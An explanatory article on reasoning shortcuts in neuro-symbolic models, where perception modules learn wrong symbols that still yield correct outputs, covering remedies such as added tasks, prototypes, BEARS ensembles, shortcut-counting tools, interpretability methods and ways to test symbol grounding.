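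If one perception module serves several tasks, fewer wrong symbols fit all the outputs, as with the car and the ambulance. How much this helps depends on the tasks. One example is the digit program that trains only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, with one classifier that reads each image separately. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues consider giving it a second output, either whether the first digit is larger or the product of the two digits.

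| Outputs used in training | Readings of the four digits that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 × 6 = 60 | 59 |
| Sum and comparison | 5 × 3 = 15 | 14 |
| Sum and product | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 |
| Sum, comparison and product | 1 | 0 |

The product rules out the shortcut that reads 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, because 3 × 6 is not 20. It does not rule out reading every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4, which still gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20 because neither depends on order. Marconato and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that the product rules out all the shortcuts. The comparison determines the order, so only the correct reading fits all three outputs.

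Someone has to supply the outputs for each added task, which for the dashcam images could mean recording what an ambulance should have done on each street. Engineers can also add rules instead of tasks, for example that a light cannot be red and green at once. On a street with a pedestrian and a green light, a module that reports the green light can then no longer report the pedestrian as a red light. But if no other rule depends on green_light, the module can satisfy the new rule by never reporting a green light. Other tasks, such as addition, have fixed rules that engineers cannot add to.

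### What training without labels can separate

Several methods discourage a module from using one symbol for different things. One adds a decoder that has to redraw the image from the symbols. In the digit example, this left 35 of the 59 shortcuts. The method is hard to apply to street scenes, where it would need help to separate a pedestrian from the background. Contrastive learning, which is easier to apply, trains the module to give the same symbols to slightly altered copies of an image and different symbols to different images. Engineers have to choose the alterations carefully, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Entropy maximisation rewards the module for using all combinations of symbols about equally often. According to Marconato and colleagues, there is no proof that contrastive learning or entropy maximisation reduces the number of shortcuts.

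None of these methods can correct a perception module that has swapped two symbols if the rule treats them alike. Suppose a module reports a pedestrian for every red light and a red light for every pedestrian. The car still stops whenever it should, a decoder can still redraw the scene, and both symbols are still in use. Because the driving rule treats the two symbols alike, swapping them changes nothing that training measures. Information about which symbol is which has to come from elsewhere, such as another task, some labels or a model that has already learned what the words mean.

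Reading objects separately in a street scene requires an object detector, which is another network that can be wrong. According to the overview, separate reading also did not prevent all shortcuts on the coloured shapes, where a module can still confuse a single object's colour with its shape.

### A few labelled examples per symbol

The remedy that Andolfi and Giunchiglia proposed in 2025 needs only a handful of labels. The network turns each image into a vector, and the average vector of a few labelled examples serves as the prototype for a symbol. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the more probable that symbol becomes. In a typical version, the probability is proportional to e^(−d), where d is the distance. If an image lies at distance 1 from the prototype for 4, at distance 3 from the prototype for 9 and far from all others, the probability of a 4 is

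e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.88.

During training, the network must also classify the labelled examples correctly by this measure.

Marconato and colleagues report that one labelled example per symbol is guaranteed to reduce the number of deterministic shortcuts as much as full labelling would, provided the images of each symbol form a separate cluster. That condition may not hold for driving scenes. Handwritten 4s resemble one another, but a red light may occupy only a few pixels of a picture that mostly shows a bus. According to the overview, prototypes prevent all shortcuts on digits, coloured shapes and three-dimensional scenes, but not on the BDD-OIA dashcam images. Full labelling does not prevent all shortcuts on those images either, so they seem to be hard for reasons beyond a shortage of labels.

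Takemura and colleagues worked out how few labels can be enough for a program to identify digits correctly. In their example, a program learns the digits 0 to 3 from two sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3, and must give each kind of image a different digit. Eight ways of assigning the digits fit both sums. Labelling a 0 also identifies the 3, because the two must add up to 3, and leaves two possible assignments. Labelling a 1 as well leaves only the correct one, so two labels are enough.

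There was no such saving on the driving tasks. On BDD-OIA, the procedure had to fix all 21 symbols one by one, and on the computer-generated version it had not removed the shortcuts after 100 rounds. But Takemura and colleagues used two to eight invented examples for each of these tasks, and a full training set would rule out more readings from the start.

### Checking a task before training

Before training a model, engineers can estimate how many shortcuts a task allows. The rsbench collection includes a program for this called countrss. It represents each map from true to learned symbols as a grid of yes-or-no entries, and builds a logical formula whose solutions are the maps that keep the outputs correct. There are usually too many solutions to list, so an approximate counter produces an estimate that has a high probability of being close. The program assumes that the module reads each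 object separately, because otherwise the formula becomes unmanageably large.

Takemura and colleagues check whether a task has any shortcuts. Their program encodes the rules and training examples as constraints, excludes the correct reading, and searches for another that satisfies the constraints. If it finds none, engineers have proof that correct outputs require correct symbols.

One task uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two sums determine how the program must read 0 and 1. The other two still come out right if the program reads images of 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Both readings use the same digit for two kinds of image, so the task has no shortcuts if the program must use a different digit for each kind.

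Of the eight rsbench tasks they examined, two passed with this one-to-one requirement and none passed without it. The requirement suits digits, but Xu (2026) argues in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that it has no natural reading for driving, where about twenty symbols share the values true and false. Xu finds a similar problem in the part of the framework that identifies shortcuts as renamings of one another, which assumes that all symbols take their values from one list. Colours, shapes and sizes have separate lists. When Xu padded the lists for the three-dimensional scenes to equal length, the analysis found no renaming that related the two solutions in 91 percent of pairs. Allowing a separate renaming for each symbol reduced that figure to zero. Engineers who rely on a certificate therefore need to check that its assumptions fit their symbols.

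Xu also tested whether this kind of analysis predicts the errors of trained networks. Ten models for each of several arithmetic tasks produced 94 cases in which wrong digits led to the right answer. All 94 involved multiplying by 0, the only weakness Xu's analysis had found. Anything times 0 is 0, so misreading the other digit doesn't change the answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved as 0 had, the errors occurred with 7 instead.

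Ordinary, unrelated misreadings at the models' error rates would be expected to produce about 62 of the 94 cases. One version of the analysis also marked twelve other answers as ambiguous, but no errors appeared there. The rules therefore show where wrong symbols can go undetected, but they are a poor guide to how often a network will produce them.

### Doubt that independent symbols cannot express

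It would help if the module gave low confidence to the symbols that any remaining shortcuts affect. Systems trained on outputs alone usually give high confidence to every symbol, partly because they treat the symbols as independent.

If the street has a pedestrian but no red light, and training has not determined which of the two symbols refers to pedestrians and which to red lights, the module should divide its probability equally between "only red_light" and "only pedestrian". The table compares this with two independent symbols that each have a probability of 0.5.

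| red_light | pedestrian | Output | Independent symbols | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | stop | 0.25 | 0 |
| true | false | stop | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| false | true | stop | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| false | false | go | 0.25 | 0 |

If the module gives red_light and pedestrian a probability of 0.5 each and treats them as independent, the probability of an empty road is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the probability of "stop" is only 0.75. As with XOR, training therefore pushes the module towards a definite answer, whether right or wrong. The module could make "stop" certain by setting red_light to 1 and leaving pedestrian at 0.5, but it would then assign probability 1 to a red light that isn't there.

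According to Marconato and colleagues, Emile van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that independence has this effect for most rule layers. Marra and colleagues point out that DeepProbLog does not have to impose independence, because its rules can make symbols depend on a shared cause.

### Networks that disagree

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) approximates the equal division by averaging several perception modules, trained one after another. Each module must produce correct outputs and is also rewarded for assigning the symbols differently from the average of the modules so far. One module might report a red light for both pedestrians and red lights, and another might report a pedestrian for both. Each module gives its symbol a probability near 1, but their average gives each symbol a probability of 0.5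 and still stops the car every time. If only one meaning of a symbol produces correct outputs, the modules must assign it the same way, and the average stays confident.

The researchers measured the effect using calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A module that is 95 percent confident and right 26 percent of the time has a gap of 0.69. The table gives the calibration error for symbols. Like BEARS, an ordinary ensemble averages several networks, but it doesn't reward them for assigning symbols differently.

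| Task | System | Alone | Ordinary ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Digit sums | Semantic loss | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Digit sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Digit sums, new pairs | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Driving, all symbols together | DeepProbLog | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Driving, symbols for forward and stop | DeepProbLog | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

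DeepProbLog's calibration error for the sums was only 0.02 on familiar pairs, so its confidence in its outputs did not reveal the problem with its symbols. BEARS greatly reduced the overconfidence on some driving symbols, but the error for all of them together was still large, at 0.58.

BEARS changes what a reader can conclude from a trace, but it does not correct the symbols. "Red light 0.5, pedestrian 0.5, therefore stop" amounts to "there was a red light or a pedestrian", which is all that correct "stop" decisions can establish. This explanation is weaker than "there was a red light", but it is true whenever the car is right to stop.

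Low confidence also shows where labels would help most. On the coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues started with ten labelled examples and then requested labels for the objects whose symbols were most uncertain. With BEARS, the symbols were over 90 percent accurate after 50 requests. With DeepProbLog's uncertainty, accuracy levelled off at about 75 percent, as it did when objects were chosen at random.

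If modules with perfect outputs disagree, the task must have shortcuts, because without them all such modules would assign the same symbols. Agreement is weaker evidence, since several modules can settle on the same shortcut. In theory, an ensemble might need one member for every map that fits, which could mean thousands for driving. The researchers found 5 to 10 sufficient in practice, though each member adds to the training required.

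Van Krieken and colleagues avoid the ensemble in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025). Their perception module starts with every symbol masked and reveals the values in steps. It treats the symbols within a step as independent, but each later step takes account of the values already revealed. On the street with the pedestrian, it might first set red_light to true or false with equal probability, then set pedestrian to the opposite value in the next step. Either way, the result is "stop". According to the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, this approach matches or improves on BEARS in calibration and in the accuracy of symbols on unfamiliar data, but it can require a lot of computation.

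### Naming symbols afterwards

Renaming symbols after training works only if the network has learned the right distinctions under the wrong names. If one symbol is true for both pedestrians and red lights, renaming it will not separate them. Marconato and colleagues think a network is unlikely to learn the right distinctions by chance.

Naming what the network represents internally is also a problem. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things because networks represent more features than they have neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks, to separate this mixed activity into features that are easier to interpret. People still have to name these features and can get the names wrong. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal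 activity, avoids this problem because its designer decides in advance what it should detect. If a probe can detect red lights, the information is present in the network, but the symbol red_light may not depend on it.

Rule extraction turns a trained network's behaviour into logical rules. NeSyFOLD, a system for image classifiers, treats each filter in a network's last convolutional layer as true or false, learns rules over these values, and names the filters after the labelled image regions they respond to. Applied to the driving system, it might produce `red_light :- round_lamp, not shop_front`. A reader could then follow part of the perception step as well. However, this rule explains red_light only if round_lamp and shop_front are themselves correctly grounded. The extracted rules must also match what the network computes, a property called fidelity that d'Avila Garcez proposes to measure.

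### Tracing the computation

In circuit analysis, researchers look for the small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Sawant and Krejčí describe the work as a cycle of dividing the network into components, proposing what each one does, and testing the proposal by intervening.

One such intervention could help explain why the car brakes for a shop sign. An engineer runs the network on a picture with a red light and stores the activity of one component, then inserts that activity while running the network on a picture of an empty street. If the symbol red_light turns on, the component carries information the symbol depends on. Repeating the test with a picture of the shop sign would show whether the sign triggers red_light through the same component.

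An engineer who disables a component and sees no change in red_light cannot conclude that the component was irrelevant. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that models can contain many independent groups of components that do exactly the same thing. Researchers have also switched off one part of a model and seen other parts take over its function.

Researchers disagree about how much to expect from mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and blame a flawed basic assumption. They note that Google DeepMind had just made such research a lower priority, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical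 Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the field on principle, arguing that its explanations are causal and falsifiable, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. This answers the suspicion that circuit explanations are just plausible stories, but it doesn't show that the field has produced enough useful ones.

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on transcripts of adults talking with children, which include notes on what was happening in the room. They gave each word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech, so a model had to learn that "book" in the notes goes with "book" in speech. They measured how much a matching note helped the model predict the spoken word. For example, if "book" had a probability of 0.20 after a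 note about a book and 0.05 after a note about a toy, the gain would be ln(0.20 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 1.4.

The models learned the link, and co-occurrence of the words could not fully explain it. Wu and colleagues traced it to the middle layers, where components called attention heads carry information from the notes to the point where the model predicts the next word. In one example, a single head linked a horse in the notes to the word "horse" in speech. They found similar patterns when images replaced the notes, and in a second type of network, but not in an older type called an LSTM.

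This suggests that researchers can sometimes locate where a network connects a word to a scene. In the main experiment, however, the "scene" was also text, so the study shows how a network links one set of codes to another. Locating the link also does not show that it is correct, since a network that confuses brake lights with red traffic lights might use the same kind of attention head.

### Does trust require looking inside?

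In *Cars and Elephants*, a post on an AI safety forum, Krueger (2022) questions the preference for reverse-engineering finished neural networks over building understandable systems from parts, which could include hybrids. John Wentworth objects in the comments that hybrids still require people to interpret the network if the symbols are to be robustly grounded. He argues that someone has to connect the symbols to the right structures inside the network for them to mean what people intend. Training a network to output certain symbols and assuming they have their intended meaning is not enough, he says, because training often produces something other than what its designers wanted.

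Krueger replies that symbols can be well grounded even if nobody has good reason to be confident that they are. He says confidence could also come from a principled understanding of how to train such systems, from empirical work, or from combining both with interpretability. He concedes that this may provide less confidence than people would like.

Digit addition and reliability testing with labelled images both support Krueger. In digit addition, correct sums can guarantee correct digits. Neither example requires looking inside the network. Wentworth's argument is stronger where such proofs and tests do not apply, such as on kinds of street that appear in neither the training data nor the test images. His use of "robustly" suggests he has such cases in mind.

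Engineers can also look inside a network without understanding all of it. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, points out that people can learn something about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Similarly, an engineer could investigate whether red_light depends on shop signs without understanding the rest of the network.

### Explaining a symbol and testing it

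Explaining why a symbol such as red_light was true requires heat maps, probes or circuits, which are all after-the-fact methods. Hybrid systems were supposed to replace after-the-fact explanations with a trace of the actual computation, but the rule trace still depends on them if it rests on a symbol that can't be explained any other way. Sawant and Krejčí report that two common after-the-fact methods, LIME and SHAP, can rank the importance of input features quite differently for classifiers that are about equally accurate.

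People can test a named symbol directly, which requires some manual labelling but much less than labelling the training set. Suppose a person checks 300 randomly chosen images in which the module reports a red light, and finds a red light in all of them. If 1 percent of such reports were false, a sample with no errors would occur only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true error rate is probably lower. Checking 300 "true" and 300 "false" reports for each of the 21 driving symbols takes 2 × 21 × 300 = 12,600 judgements, compared with about 336,000 to label every symbol in the 16,000 training images.

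To test whether the module detects a rare hazard, engineers would have to collect images that show the hazard and count how many the module misses. If only one image in a thousand shows the hazard, a module that never reports it would still pass the check of 300 "false" reports about 74 percent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰).

Random samples also provide little evidence about performance in places they do not come from, where performance depends on how the network computes the symbol. A module that responds to the lamp itself will probably still work in another city, but one that responds to the kind of pole the lamp usually hangs from may not, even if both made no errors in the test.
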